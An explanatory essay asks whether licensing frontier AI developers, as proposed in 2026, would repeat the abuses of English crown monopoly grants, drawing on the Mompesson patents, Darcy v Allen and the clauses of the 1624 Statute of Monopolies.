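# Would licensing frontier AI developers repeat the abuses that led to the Statute of Monopolies?

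## What is the difference between a monopoly grant and a licence?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In 2026 the heads of some of these companies asked for laws that would let a government stop them from releasing a model. Critics answered that a government permit would chiefly protect the firms that already held one. England had a similar dispute over exclusive rights to trade. Its monarchs sold them and gave them away, often claiming a public benefit, until Parliament outlawed most such grants in the Statute of Monopolies of 1624. Whether an AI licence would bring back the old abuses depends a good deal on the kind of licence, because the kinds have little in common.

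On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined five principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The most relevant here, quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), is that the government should be able to block a model's commercial release, and also its training and use inside the company, if it poses an unacceptable risk to the public. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argued that compliance is a fixed cost, which a big developer can absorb but a firm with many small custom models cannot. However, under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, the rules would apply only to companies with over $500 million in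 AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they wished, to stop seeking a waiver of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to rely for discipline on product liability, the law that makes a producer pay for harm its product causes.

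Some critics want more regulation but distrust the people proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race, and preparing to sell its shares to the public, when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a plan for regulating it. An interested party can be right, but its motive is a reason to read the terms of a permit closely, and that requires defining some terms first.

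### The basic terms

Letters patent were open documents by which the crown granted a right, an office or a privilege to a named person or body. Lawyers now use the word "patent" mostly for inventions, but Elizabethan patents covered much more. *Generally Inconvenient* (Dent, 2009) gives examples that include the manufacture of sailcloth and glass, and Sir Edward Dyer's control over the tanning industry. Some letters patent were monopoly grants, which gave one holder the sole right to make, sell, import or use something. English judges examined one such grant, over playing cards, in Darcy v Allen. Others were dispensing grants, which let a private person sell exemptions from a law or collect its penalties. One dispensing grant gave its holder the fines from landowners who broke an Act obliging anyone with 60 acres or more to grow hemp.

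A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, such as flying passengers. The crown's monopoly grants barred everyone except the holder from a trade. Under a licensing law, an authority permits every applicant who qualifies, however many there are. If the authority will only ever issue one licence, that licence is in effect a monopoly grant, because it shuts out all rivals.

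The crown blurred the distinction between monopoly grants and licences. Dent explains that because it had no body of paid public inspectors, it used letters patent to put private people in charge of overseeing trades such as alehouses. Some holders were in effect licensing authorities who earned a private income from the role.

Economists use "rent" to mean income above what a competitive market would pay, which a seller earns because others cannot enter. If competing sellers would charge twelve pence for a pack of cards, and a sole seller with the same costs charges eighteen, the extra sixpence is rent. An incumbent is a firm already established in a market when lawmakers write a rule or a rival tries to enter. For a start-up training its first large model, OpenAI is an incumbent.

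Regulatory capture is regulation steered towards the interest of the regulated industry and away from the public's. The usual modern definition comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes it in full. It includes two conditions that people tend to leave out when arguing about capture. The steering must be consistent or repeated, and the industry must have intended it and acted to bring it about. A rule that accidentally ruins small firms is therefore a barrier to entry but not capture. Sacks's point about fixed costs, if he is right, establishes the barrier, but showing capture requires evidence of what the companies intended and did.

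### From registration to exclusive grant

States control entry into a business in ways that run from very light to total.

| Form of control | What the state requires | Who may enter | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The firm gives its name and describes its activity | Anyone who files | The firm; the authority only keeps the list |
| Disclosure duty | The firm reports or publishes set facts, such as safety tests | Anyone who reports | The firm; the authority can punish silence or falsehood |
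| Safety approval | The product or operator meets a safety standard first | Everyone who meets it, however many | A regulator, often relying on outside testers |
| Entry control | The applicant fits under a cap, or shows that the market needs another firm | Those for whom the regulator finds room | A regulator, sometimes after incumbents have objected |
| Exclusive grant | Everyone but the holder stays out | The holder | The ruler or legislature that makes the grant |

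American law on frontier AI has so far been mostly near the top of the table. Amodei's essay, also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as disclosure laws that Anthropic supported. It then argues for safety approval modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft.

Safety approval and entry control are both licences, and much of the disagreement over "licensing" comes from people having different kinds in mind. Safety approval holds every applicant to the same test, however many came before, while entry control lets a regulator reject a safe applicant because the market already has enough firms. A city does this openly when it caps the number of taxis.

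In practice, a licence can work like a monopoly grant. If a safety test costs so much that only three companies in the world can pass it, the regulator has in effect capped the market at three. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for frontier AI, cites several analyses that expect a similar outcome, and describes lobbying by large firms against smaller competitors as one route to it. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, favours considering licences but also warns that sprawling or overbroad requirements could lock in a handful of powerful companies.

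Smith also shows that one AI system might need several permits. The owner of a data centre could need a licence for the computing hardware, and the developer could need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. A legislature need not use the same form of control at every stage. A country could register data centres, require safety approval for release, and leave training unregulated, so a would-be competitor would learn very little from hearing that it "licenses AI".

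### Too strict for newcomers, too weak for the public

People use "capture" for two failures that call for opposite repairs.

Incumbents may obtain or defend rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. The economist George Stigler, whom *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, held that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A standard example is the limits on cotton dust in American textile mills. The economist Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that the large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied, presumably because any newcomer would now have to bear the same capital cost. Carpenter and Moss, who reprint the passage, think it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule can also survive through inertia, because American institutions make any change of law difficult, or because the public likes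 it. At the end of the same volume, they go further and find no compelling evidence left for the old view that powerful incumbents inevitably get their entry barriers.

That seems a fair criticism of "inevitably", but the narrower worry remains that costs can keep rivals out even if nobody plans it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that heavy compliance costs may unintentionally entrench incumbents in AI, because only large developers can pay them.

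In the other failure, the industry gets rules or inspectors too weak to protect anyone. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a columnist whom Carpenter and Moss quote called the responsible US agency a "rubber stamp" for BP. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the federal railway commission. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision was almost entirely nominal, yet satisfied the public's demand for it. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it records only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to become.

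So far, researchers studying AI have worried more about weak rules than strict ones. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts, whose main fears were that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation skewed towards some goals over others. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* reports 249 instances of known influence patterns in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025. Neither study measures how often companies get the rules they want, because the interviews record expectations and the articles come from moments when lobbying was busiest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* comes closer to measuring outcomes. It compares US state bills through June 2026 and finds that the most demanding failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This pattern is consistent with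 both companies succeeding in weakening the rules and ordinary legislative caution.

Loosening a rule helps start-ups but may put the public at risk, and tightening it may do the reverse. A bad enough rule can harm both, such as a test that takes a year, costs millions and still misses the dangerous models.

Some pressures on a regulator fall outside the definition of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry, as a further difficulty for any central AI regulator. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adds the possibility that the regulator itself abuses its power, a danger Elizabethan merchants would have recognised.

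### Four questions for any permission system

Four questions distinguish a monopoly grant from a licence better than the name on the document does. They are whether the state limits the number of holders, who profits when it refuses an applicant, whether the applicant can challenge the refusal, and whether the permission expires. The same questions apply to a grant over playing cards and to a permit for an AI model.

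A cap on the number of permits can create rent, whatever the reason for the cap. If more firms want to enter than the cap allows, a permit becomes an asset, and its owner has a reason to spend money defending it. A safety standard with no cap creates rent only to the extent that few firms can meet it.

The second question is awkward even for honest regulators. Under a monopoly grant, the holder profited from every exclusion, and so did the crown if it took a share. An agency that refuses an unsafe aircraft earns nothing by it, but a rival manufacturer still keeps a customer. Somebody nearly always gains from a refusal, so it is more useful to ask whether they influence the decision. Amodei would allow private organisations, authorised and inspected by the government, to do the testing, in which case the answer could depend largely on who pays them.

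Amodei asks that decisions to block a model follow a well-defined administrative process, so that officials cannot act arbitrarily or in secret. This would be a useful safeguard, but it is weaker than a right to challenge the refusal in an independent court. Elizabeth I made a concession on legal challenge in 1597, when her Lord Keeper promised the Commons that her grants would face the "true touchstone of the law".

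A short term for a monopoly grant is good for rivals, because they can enter the market when it expires. The holder of a safety approval must instead go back to the regulator when it expires, and the regulator can then apply what has been learned since the approval was given. But each renewal costs money and gives officials power over the firm that they may misuse.

### Crown and Parliament

Under Elizabeth I (1558–1603) and James I (1603–1625), the monarch decided when Parliament met and when it dispersed. Parliament's strongest power was over money, because by long custom the crown could not levy new direct taxes without its consent. The monarch could issue letters patent without that consent, under the royal prerogative, the powers a monarch could exercise alone. Elizabeth's Lord Keeper in 1597 called the prerogative "the chiefest flower of her garden". A monopoly grant let the monarch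 reward a courtier or raise money without going to the Commons, and the public paid through higher prices.

The grants also had respectable purposes. Dent names three: more employment, a better balance of trade, and the delegation of governing work that the state was too small to do itself. The members of the House of Commons who attacked the grants did not speak for the whole public. By one estimate, the House directly represented about a third of adult men. Some members defended the great London trading companies, while others spoke for competing ports such as Bristol and Newcastle, which wanted those companies' privileges cut back. Bad harvests and a shortage of coin intensified the complaints. According to Dent, patents remained an "allowed" point of conflict throughout James's reign, one on which the Commons could oppose the crown.

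## How did crown monopolies work, and who was harmed?

A crown grant usually began with a petition from a promoter, known as a projector. In it he described a public problem, offered to deal with it, and asked for letters patent giving him the necessary powers and an income. Most projectors could not present a petition to the monarch themselves, so they shared the proceeds with somebody who could. Paterson's *Corruption, Conspiracy and Collusion* (2023) describes James I's court as swarming with projectors. Courtiers used their closeness to the king to win grants for themselves and others.

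In 1611 four partners wanted the sole right to make the gold and silver thread used in lace. One of them, Dyke, told the Commons in 1621 that the Countess of Bedford had kept a sixth share for herself, according to the clerk's notes in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 1*. A man named Milton devised a 1618 patent for policing alehouses, but nobody could find him by the time Parliament investigated. Four courtiers had presented his petition, including Christopher Villiers, whose brother George, the future Duke of Buckingham, was James I's favourite.

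The king then passed the petition to referees, officials who reported on whether the scheme was lawful and "convenient", meaning good for the public. Soon after his accession, James also set up a standing commission to consider such requests. Price (1906), in *The English Patents of Monopoly*, thinks these checks could have stopped most of the bad grants if officials had used them properly. When the Commons questioned Sir Giles Mompesson about his patent to license inns, he named his referees (British History Online, 27 February 1621). Francis Bacon, then attorney-general, had not wanted to decide the legal question alone, so James added three judges. Four other men, including two secretaries of state, considered whether the scheme was good for the public. All the referees approved it, though the lawyers gave their opinion only orally.

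A grant took effect when the keeper of the Great Seal sealed it, so the keeper could delay it by refusing. Lord Ellesmere refused for seventeen months to seal a second patent for gold and silver thread before he gave way. When he also refused to seal the inns patent, James ordered it sealed. Bacon succeeded him in 1617 and was far more willing to seal grants. Price holds that the grants became worse and more numerous from about then.

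The holder had to find anyone infringing his monopoly, and he usually appointed deputies to do it. These deputies could search premises and seize goods, and many traders had to buy a licence from the holder to continue their own work. If a trader resisted, the Privy Council, the monarch's inner body of ministers, might summon him and make him attend until it chose to dismiss him. Price found unusually many of these summonses over starch.

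By the early 1600s, new patents generally contained a clause that let the crown cancel them if they proved "inconvenient to the commonwealth". Price thinks this clause made officials more willing to approve doubtful grants, since they could revoke them later.

### What the crown received

The Exchequer, the royal treasury, did badly out of most grants. Elizabeth's patent-holders usually owed a token yearly payment and often defaulted on it. Price doubts that the payments even covered the cost of protecting the holders. Where a holder paid more, the money was generally meant to replace customs revenue lost when a domestic monopoly displaced imports.

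The crown gained from monopolies chiefly by not having to pay people. Elizabeth had no regular fund for salaries, and an official record of 1590 describes the salt patent of Thomas Wilkes as "a principal part of his maintenance". She used the starch patent to collect a debt. Its first holder, a courtier named Young, owed her £9,000. When he gave up the patent in return for £500 a year, she took the £500.

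Price thinks salaries would have been better for the nation, but more money for salaries would have meant asking the Commons for a tax. Early Stuart Libels, a collection of political verse, describes James's patents as a convenient alternative.

Sometimes the crown did not keep even a large payment. From about 1614, a group with a new coal-fired process for making glass paid an unusually high £1,000 a year. The crown used the money to pay a pension to the previous patent-holder, whose rights it had cancelled in the group's favour.

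### New industries, old goods and powers of government

The earliest Elizabethan grants resembled modern patents for inventions. In 1559 an Italian, Giacopo Acontio, asked for protection for his furnaces and "wheel-machines", arguing that inventors spend heavily on experiments and others then copy the result for nothing. Between 1561 and 1570 the crown issued twelve patents for chemical products and processes and six for mechanical inventions, at first for ten years each. Bringing a foreign technique to England for the first time counted as invention. Such a grant did little harm to English workers, because few or none of them were yet in the trade.

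In the 1580s the crown began granting sole rights over goods that English people were already making. It gave the rights to salt, starch, paper and whale oil to men who did not claim to have introduced them. It had given two of the queen's pensioners the sole right to playing cards in 1576, and it later gave a groom of her privy chamber the right to vinegar. These grants turned established tradesmen into offenders. A London haberdasher who ignored the cards patent was sued in Darcy v Allen.

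Other grants gave a private person a government power, such as the power to exempt people from a law. Price points out that the holder of such a dispensing grant would earn the most by selling exemptions at a price many people could afford. Some of the laws were bad. According to one contemporary complaint, tanners could obey only six of the fifteen clauses in the Act that regulated their trade. Parliament had also banned the export of many raw materials that English workshops could not use up, and Price concludes that licences to export them probably did more good than harm.

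A patent could also turn inspection into a private business. The Duke of Lennox held a patent to inspect and seal new kinds of cloth. Clothmakers alleged that his deputies seized cloth violently and delayed inspections until owners paid a bribe or missed the market. Later complainants accused the deputies of renting out the official stamps, letting drapers seal their own cloth without inspection.

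### Mompesson and the inns

Mompesson's patent to license inns was the crown grant most like a modern licensing law. Mompesson was a well-connected member of Parliament. His wife's sister had married Edward Villiers, Buckingham's half-brother, as Jones recounts in *1623, Dame Katharine Mompesson pleads for permission for her husband to return*.

He proposed that commissioners should license inns throughout the country, to control innkeepers and stop them from overcharging travellers. Justices of the peace, the local magistrates, licensed alehouses but could not license inns. The assize judges, who toured the counties to hear trials, possibly could. The commissioners would write out each licence, and an assize judge would sign it for a fee of five shillings, although he had no means of knowing whether the inn was respectable.

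The patent of 1617 named Mompesson and two other commissioners. A House of Lords committee later found that the other two had contributed only their names. The patent set no scale of charges, and although the money was supposed to go to the Exchequer, most of it seems to have ended up with Mompesson, who answered to nobody. He therefore had an incentive to license as many inns as he could and charge each as much as it would pay. Unlike the holder of the playing-card patent, who profited by keeping competitors out, Mompesson profited by letting more people into the trade. Applicants whom the magistrates had already turned away would have been among his most eager customers.

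The Lords committee reported, in *House of Lords Journal Volume 3* (British History Online), that the patent entitled Mompesson to a list of all the alehouse-keepers whom magistrates had shut down for bad behaviour, and that he used the list to set them up again as innkeepers. The committee also reported that he threatened several justices of the peace with the Privy Council.

By the committee's count, Mompesson began proceedings against 4,000 people for keeping inns without a licence or for the prices they charged for horse fodder. He brought two of these cases to trial. If that is right, he was hardly trying to win judgments, and he must have gained something from the summons itself. Many innkeepers would have paid to end a lawsuit in a distant court, and John Pym told the Commons that Mompesson had taken such payments.

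The figure of 4,000 comes from Mompesson's accusers. He had fled by the time they reported it, so nobody challenged it on his behalf, and the Lords were preparing to sentence him. But he had already confessed to the Commons that he was the projector and offered whatever satisfaction the House required.

Lawyers disagreed about whether inns needed licences at all. According to British History Online's entry for 7 March, Sir Edward Coke, a former chief justice, told the Commons that he had once asked several judges, who thought they did not. William Noy, another lawyer in the Commons, argued that anyone could open an inn, and that the authorities could take down his sign if he kept a disorderly one. If Noy was right, England could already act against bad inns at no cost to honest innkeepers.

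### Alehouses and gold thread

Alehouses, unlike inns, had a licensing law. An Act of 1552 required their keepers to get a licence from the justices and sign a bond to keep good order. The patent of 1618 named two men, Dixon and Almon, to pursue keepers who had broken their bonds, in return for half the money forfeited. Sir Francis Michell, a deputy lieutenant of Middlesex, helped run the scheme.

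Noy reported on the patent for a Commons committee in May 1621, in a speech summarized on British History Online. He described clerks who put up to sixty names in a single warrant, and keepers who came when summoned, found no charge ready, and were arrested again. One clerk made £200 a year writing these warrants at a penny each, which would mean 48,000 a year if the figure is right. Another member said that the patentees had sent for almost 30,000 people. A third, Mallett, denied claims of 70,000 or 80,000, although he thought the patent was the worst grievance of the Parliament. All these numbers come from the patent's opponents, and they differ enough to suggest that nobody had counted.

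Noy also reported that the patentees sold their rights county by county and town by town. The rights to some counties sold for £100, and those to Grimsby for £14. He added that Michell encouraged buyers by praising the abundance of alehouses. A buyer would want plenty of offenders in his district, so he had little reason to stop the offences.

The thread patent depended on a claim that the craft was new to England. The Privy Council had investigated and concluded that earlier attempts had never properly established the craft there. However, a very old man told the Commons that he had been making gold wire for over fifty years. Wire is not quite the same as finished thread, but the House was convinced and condemned the patents with no votes against.

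Other makers kept working despite the patent, so in 1618 James took the whole manufacture into royal hands. Mompesson and Michell, his most active commissioners, then tried to make traders sign bonds. The bonds required silk merchants to buy thread only from the king's agents or forfeit £100. A Commons committee heard that some who refused spent five weeks in the Fleet prison, until James freed them at the City of London's request. He said he would not govern his people by bonds. The Lords committee found warrants with missing or altered dates, and reported that agents had broken into houses and seized goods. Mompesson admitted several of these wrongs and compensated many of the victims.

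Dyke said the backers meant to give Christopher Villiers £800 of the yearly profits, Edward Villiers £500 and the king £200. Edward had put £4,000 into the business. Michell admitted to drawing £100 a year for enforcing the commission.

### Prices, quality and livelihoods

Most of the evidence of harm comes from petitions, whose writers wanted something. Paterson shows that petitioners chose language that would appeal to members of Parliament, and that their real grievances are hard to separate from tactics. Many petitioners were also defending privileges of their own. In a 1621 debate, one member complained that the holder of a lighthouse patent charged ships ten times what Trinity House, the seamen's corporation, had charged. Another replied that Trinity House was itself a monopoly. Patent-holders' admissions and the government's actions against its own grants are therefore better evidence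 than the complaints.

On prices, Dyke himself conceded that his partnership bought metal and sold thread by different systems of weights, which differed by a third. A grant over logwood, an imported dye, provides similar evidence from the government's side. In 1604 James gave a courtier, Sir Arthur Aston, and his partners the sole right to import it. The London dyers petitioned repeatedly, which angered the king. But Paterson relates in *'Bloodsuckers of the Commonwealth'* that the crown reissued the grant in November 1605 because Aston's charges were too high.

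Some patent-holders could not supply the markets they had closed to competitors. In 1617 London glaziers complained of a severe shortage of glass, and the Privy Council temporarily let a rival manufacturer stay in business because the patent-holder could not meet demand. Fowles, Dyke's partner in the thread business, had promised to supply the whole kingdom and failed. The crown then licensed imports, and traders had to pay five or six shillings on each packet.

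The evidence on quality is more disputed. The Commons committee reported that makers had adulterated the thread with white lead and arsenic, and that the work had crippled a man. Dyke said that nobody falsified the thread while he was involved. Fowles admitted to one dishonest workman, whom he had dismissed. Even that admission would have been unwelcome to the government, which was defending the patent as a way to build up a skilled trade.

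The starch patent best shows how monopolies affected livelihoods. The London Grocers, who had sold most of the starch, could now trade only on the patent holders' terms. Price found that the holders licensed just four works for London and its surroundings, because a few large works were easier to control. When the monopoly ended, many small makers started up, although total output did not rise, so the main losers were the people the patent had kept out of the trade. The patent was officially meant to save wheat for bread, but by several accounts the licensed makers used good wheat flour. The Lords committee made the largest claim, that the thread patents had caused the "Undoing of Thousands", but no count supports it.

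### The cost of competing for a grant

Besides paying higher prices, a country may waste whatever people spend on trying to win a privilege. Suppose that a grant will bring its holder rent worth V, and that n identical bidders spend money on gifts, lawyers and attendance at court. In the standard contest model, a bidder's chance of winning equals his share of everything spent. If he spends x and the others together spend S, he can expect to gain

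V × x/(x + S) − x.

Each bidder keeps spending until one more pound adds exactly one pound to his expected winnings, which happens when V × S/(x + S)² = 1. Because the bidders are identical, S equals (n − 1)x. Each bidder therefore spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

If two bidders compete for a grant worth £1,000, each spends £250, for a total of £500. Five bidders spend £160 each, or £800 in total, and ten spend £900 in total. The winner among five gains £840, but the five as a group gain only £200, and the public still pays the whole £1,000 through higher prices or fees.

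The share of the £800 that the country loses depends on how the bidders spend it. A bribe moves money from a projector to a courtier, who can spend it on something useful. But the months a projector spends waiting at court produce nothing, and neither does his rivals' work petitioning against him.

The model also gives every bidder the same chance, which James's court did not. A brother of the royal favourite could win while spending little, and outsiders, knowing this, might not bother to compete. That would make the total smaller than the formula gives. But the formula covers only one contest, and at James's court the competition continued after a grant was won. Price reports that holders constantly had to fight off rival projects. In 1617 the Privy Council promised the holders of a steel patent that it would hear no more petitions against them. Within three years it had ordered proceedings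 against another steel patent and was backing an application for yet another.

### Were the grants real instruments of policy?

Price wrote that corrupt courtiers had turned a system for encouraging new crafts into a "system of plunder". Dent and other historians give more weight to the public purposes that officials declared at the time. On their account, many grants were ordinary tools of government, even if some holders were greedy.

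Much evidence supports this view, some of it in Price's own study. The export licences relieved producers from laws that could have ruined them. The coal-fired glass furnaces answered a real fear that England was running out of timber for its navy. The second thread patent was argued over for seventeen months, which would have been strange for a simple favour. James made a similar defence in *His Majesties Speech in the Vpper House of Parliament* (1621), telling the Lords that he had passed the patents with caution so that nobody would abuse them when carrying them out.

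The inns patent fits part of this account. Nobody clearly had the power to license inns, and the magistrates' record with alehouses gave little reason to leave inns to them. The Privy Council had already rebuked justices for granting so many alehouse licences, and in 1616 James complained that alehouses sheltered thieves. The referees who approved Mompesson's scheme differed in character and politics, so it is unlikely that they all approved it to enrich him. His critics also had interests at stake, since many members of the Commons were justices and resented an outsider who overrode them.

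James's distinction between a sound grant and its abuse is harder to accept, because the scheme was faulty before Mompesson sold any licences. The commissioners could charge what they liked and had to account to nobody, and the judges who signed the licences could not tell a good inn from a bad one. The referees may well have wanted orderly inns, but they approved terms under which Mompesson earned as much from a disorderly inn as from a respectable one.

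## What did Parliament forbid in 1624?

The Statute of Monopolies came after more than fifty years of complaint. The Speaker of the Commons mentioned monopolies briefly in a speech of January 1567, but no debate followed. In April 1571, during a Commons debate on a tax for Elizabeth, a member named Bell said that royal licences enriched a few and impoverished everyone else, and that people would pay the tax more willingly if something were done about them. Nachbar, in *Monopoly, Mercantilism, and Intellectual Property*, knows of no earlier member who linked such grants to taxation. The surviving accounts disagree about whether Bell meant only licences to break statutes or monopoly grants as well. The Privy Council reprimanded him, and the Commons did not take up the subject again for a quarter of a century.

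### Elizabeth's concession and the playing-card case

In 1597 Elizabeth promised to let the courts examine her patents. When the next Parliament met in 1601, the Privy Council was still halting lawsuits over them, and opponents produced a list of patents she had granted since her promise. Once the Commons had voted her a generous tax, Laurence Hide introduced a bill to declare the law on monopolies.

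Members spent much of the debate on whether to proceed by bill or by petition. A petition would leave the remedy to Queen Elizabeth, while a bill would limit her power. Supporters of the bill replied that the last petition had produced only a promise. Some members feared that Elizabeth would sell exemptions from any act they passed. Francis Bacon, defending the crown, denied that the House could judge the prerogative, although Dent notes that even he called dispensing grants "hateful". Bacon also found a weakness in Hide's bill, which spared corporations. He complained that members cried out if the queen gave a monopoly to a servant, but if she gave one to a company of burgesses, "that, forsooth, is no monopoly".

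Elizabeth ended the argument by offering to make the reforms herself. In a proclamation of 28 November, she cancelled the patents for salt, vinegar, starch and several other goods. She left others in force, including those for playing cards, glass and steel, but let anyone harmed by them sue. She also stopped the Privy Council from writing letters to help patent-holders. But in the same proclamation she threatened severe punishment for anyone who "seditiously or contemptuously" questioned her power to make grants.

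Allen, a London haberdasher, soon infringed the playing-card patent, and its holder, Edward Darcy, sued him. Darcy was a groom of the queen's privy chamber and had the sole right to import, make and sell cards. According to the report of the case reprinted by Applied Antitrust, Elizabeth had justified an earlier version of the grant, in 1588, by saying that she wanted able men to farm instead of making cards and that servants and apprentices were playing too much.

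Edward Coke, then attorney-general, argued for Darcy with Fleming, the other crown law officer. They called cards a "vanity", which the queen could suppress or tolerate as she chose. Fuller, arguing for Allen, pointed out that Darcy claimed to have imported 4,000 gross of cards for the "necessary use" of her subjects, which was inconsistent with discouraging them from playing. Fuller accepted one kind of monopoly. Anyone who brought a new trade or machine into the country by his own expense or wit could have the sole use of it for a reasonable time, until others had learned it.

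The judges decided for Allen in 1603, just after the queen's death. According to Coke's report, they held that every monopoly raises prices, worsens the goods, and impoverishes the craftsmen who used to make them. They also held that the queen had been deceived about the grant, which let them cancel it without blaming her.

Historians have good reason to doubt that these were the judges' reasons. English courts did not yet regularly issue written opinions, so our account of the reasoning depends on Coke, who had argued for the losing side and published his report only in 1615. By then he was a chief justice, and that year he advised the Privy Council that a salt patent was void. Price takes the lawyers' speeches from two other reporters, Moore and Noy, but cites only Coke for what the judges held. The list of harms may therefore partly reflect Coke's later opinions.

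The decision was also narrower than its fame suggests. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Statute of Monopolies 1624*, points out that it set out principles for judging monopolies without making all of them void. Nachbar thinks that it made no new law and that its importance was political, because it carried out the bargain of 1601. The decision did not end the crown's involvement in the playing card trade. In 1616 James gave Sir Richard Coningsby an office for inspecting and sealing cards.

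### From petitions to impeachment

In May 1603 the new king suspended existing monopoly grants, except those of corporations and trading companies, until his council could examine them. The following year the judges went further on dispensing grants, advising that the king could not give a subject the power to enforce a penal statute, meaning a law that imposes fines or forfeitures. Parliament had entrusted that power to the king, and in the judges' experience people who had been promised the fines acted more violently. If the king wanted to reward an informer, he should wait until he had received the money. The alehouse patent of 1618 went against this advice by promising two men half the forfeitures in advance.

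In 1606 the Commons petitioned James about several patents, including the Duke of Lennox's for inspecting cloth. James defended that patent but promised to let the courts judge it. In July 1610 the Commons complained that he had not done so and that the abuses had grown. He replied with the *Book of Bounty*, a printed declaration that monopolies and dispensing grants were against the law. He forbade anyone to ask him for such grants, except for new inventions that did not raise prices or harm trade. But he kept making grants, and in 1620 the letter-writer John Chamberlain reported that people had complained of eight or nine monopolies at James's accession and that there were now said to be "so many scores".

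James needed money when Parliament met in 1621, and trade was depressed. Sir Edward Sackville told the Commons that they had to consider the king's supply and his subjects' grievances, "which are monopolies". According to Paterson, tradesmen could complain to the Commons' committee for grievances more cheaply than they could promote a bill. The Stationers' Company, for example, petitioned against a patent for printing on one side of a sheet of paper. Patent-holders also petitioned, accusing their opponents of faction and self-interest. The word "monopoly" became so damaging that, as Dent notes, members used it against a bill to ban fine-mesh fishing nets.

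The Commons now revived impeachment, a procedure unused since the fifteenth century, in which they accused an offender and the Lords tried him. The Commons first tried to punish Sir Francis Michell themselves, found that they had no power to do so, and left him to the Lords, who stripped him of his knighthood and barred him from public office. Mompesson escaped punishment by fleeing. Buckingham and his brothers were too powerful to impeach.

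The Commons then turned to the referees who had approved the grants. Members could hardly prosecute a king, but they could deter his advisers from telling him what he wanted to hear. They dropped the inquiry only when James and Buckingham disowned the abuses and promised to correct them. Bacon had approved bad patents as attorney-general, as a referee and as keeper of the Great Seal. The Lords convicted him of taking bribes as a judge, but Price says that anger over the patents largely inspired the impeachment.

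James cancelled the patents for inns, alehouses and gold thread, and later eighteen others. He left seventeen more for the courts to judge. Dent finds almost no sign that he resisted. The Privy Council had decided beforehand to let the Commons choose their targets. Dent also warns against explaining Mompesson's fall by his patent alone. Mompesson had made enemies by hunting for "concealed" crown lands, which private owners had been treating as their own.

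### The act, clause by clause

Late in 1621 the Lords rejected a bill against monopolies, apparently because its wording was unflattering to the king. The drafters of 1624 were more tactful. They began by praising the *Book of Bounty*, and blamed the grants made since then on "untrue pretences of public good". The main clauses are in IPMall's *English Statute of Monopolies of 1623*. (Lawyers often use the earlier date because the session began in February, and the English year then began in March.)

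Clause 1 voided all grants, past or future, of the sole right to buy, sell, make, work or use anything in England and Wales. It also voided grants of power to exempt people from the law, and any proclamation or warrant that supported either kind of grant.

At a conference in April, the Lord Chief Justice asked for a definition of "monopoly". Coke, who had drafted the bill, refused to put one in the bill because, he said, definitions in law are very dangerous. According to the members' diaries in British History Online's *19th April 1624* (2015), he did define it aloud as a claim to use alone what by right is common to many. Under this definition, a man who introduced a new trade took nothing from anyone.

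Clause 2 required the validity of grants to be decided only under the common law. Parliament aimed this at the Privy Council, which had often protected patent-holders by summoning their rivals or stopping lawsuits. Clause 3 barred every person and corporation from holding or using a forbidden grant.

Clause 4 gave people a reason to sue a patent-holder who hindered them or seized their goods, because they could recover three times the damage and twice their legal costs. The defendant could not use a royal protection to avoid the suit, and he could have only one imparlance, a type of adjournment.

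Under the same clause, anyone who used an order or warrant from outside the court to delay such a suit, or to stop the winner from enforcing a judgment, would suffer the penalties of praemunire. This was an old offence punishable by loss of property and imprisonment. The Lords asked what would happen to a judge who delayed a suit because the king had sent him a message, or to a privy councillor who wrote on behalf of a royal servant. One diary records the answer that they ought to suffer the penalty. Coke called the clause a good defence "against all messages and letters whatsoever".

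Clauses 5 and 6 protected inventions by allowing existing patents for new manufactures to run for up to twenty-one years and future ones for up to fourteen. Each patent had to go to the "true and first inventor" of something that nobody else in England was using at the time of the grant. The patent could not break the law, raise prices at home, damage trade or be "generally inconvenient".

The bill originally protected only existing invention patents, but the Lords persuaded the Commons to add future ones. The Lords also objected to the word "inconvenient", because something might be inconvenient in one place and still do more good than harm, so the Commons agreed to "generally inconvenient". Coke would not allow a patent for merely improving an old invention, which he compared to putting a new button on an old cloak. He later wrote that an invention was inconvenient if it put many labourers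 out of work, so even a real inventor could lose his patent.

The remaining clauses were mostly exemptions. Clause 7 protected any privilege that an Act of Parliament had confirmed. Clause 8 let the king authorise judges and magistrates to settle penalties under a statute once the defendant had answered the charge. The other exemptions protected particular trades and bodies, often after some bargaining.

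| Exempted grants | Terms of the exemption, or arguments made for it |
|---|---|
| Charters of towns, guilds and merchant companies | The Lords feared that the bill would take away the king's power to create corporations |
| Printing | The crown's lawyer claimed it as a prerogative of all kings; the printers had been content with eleven years, but the exemption had no limit |
| Saltpetre, gunpowder, cannon and shot | The kingdom's defence depended on them |
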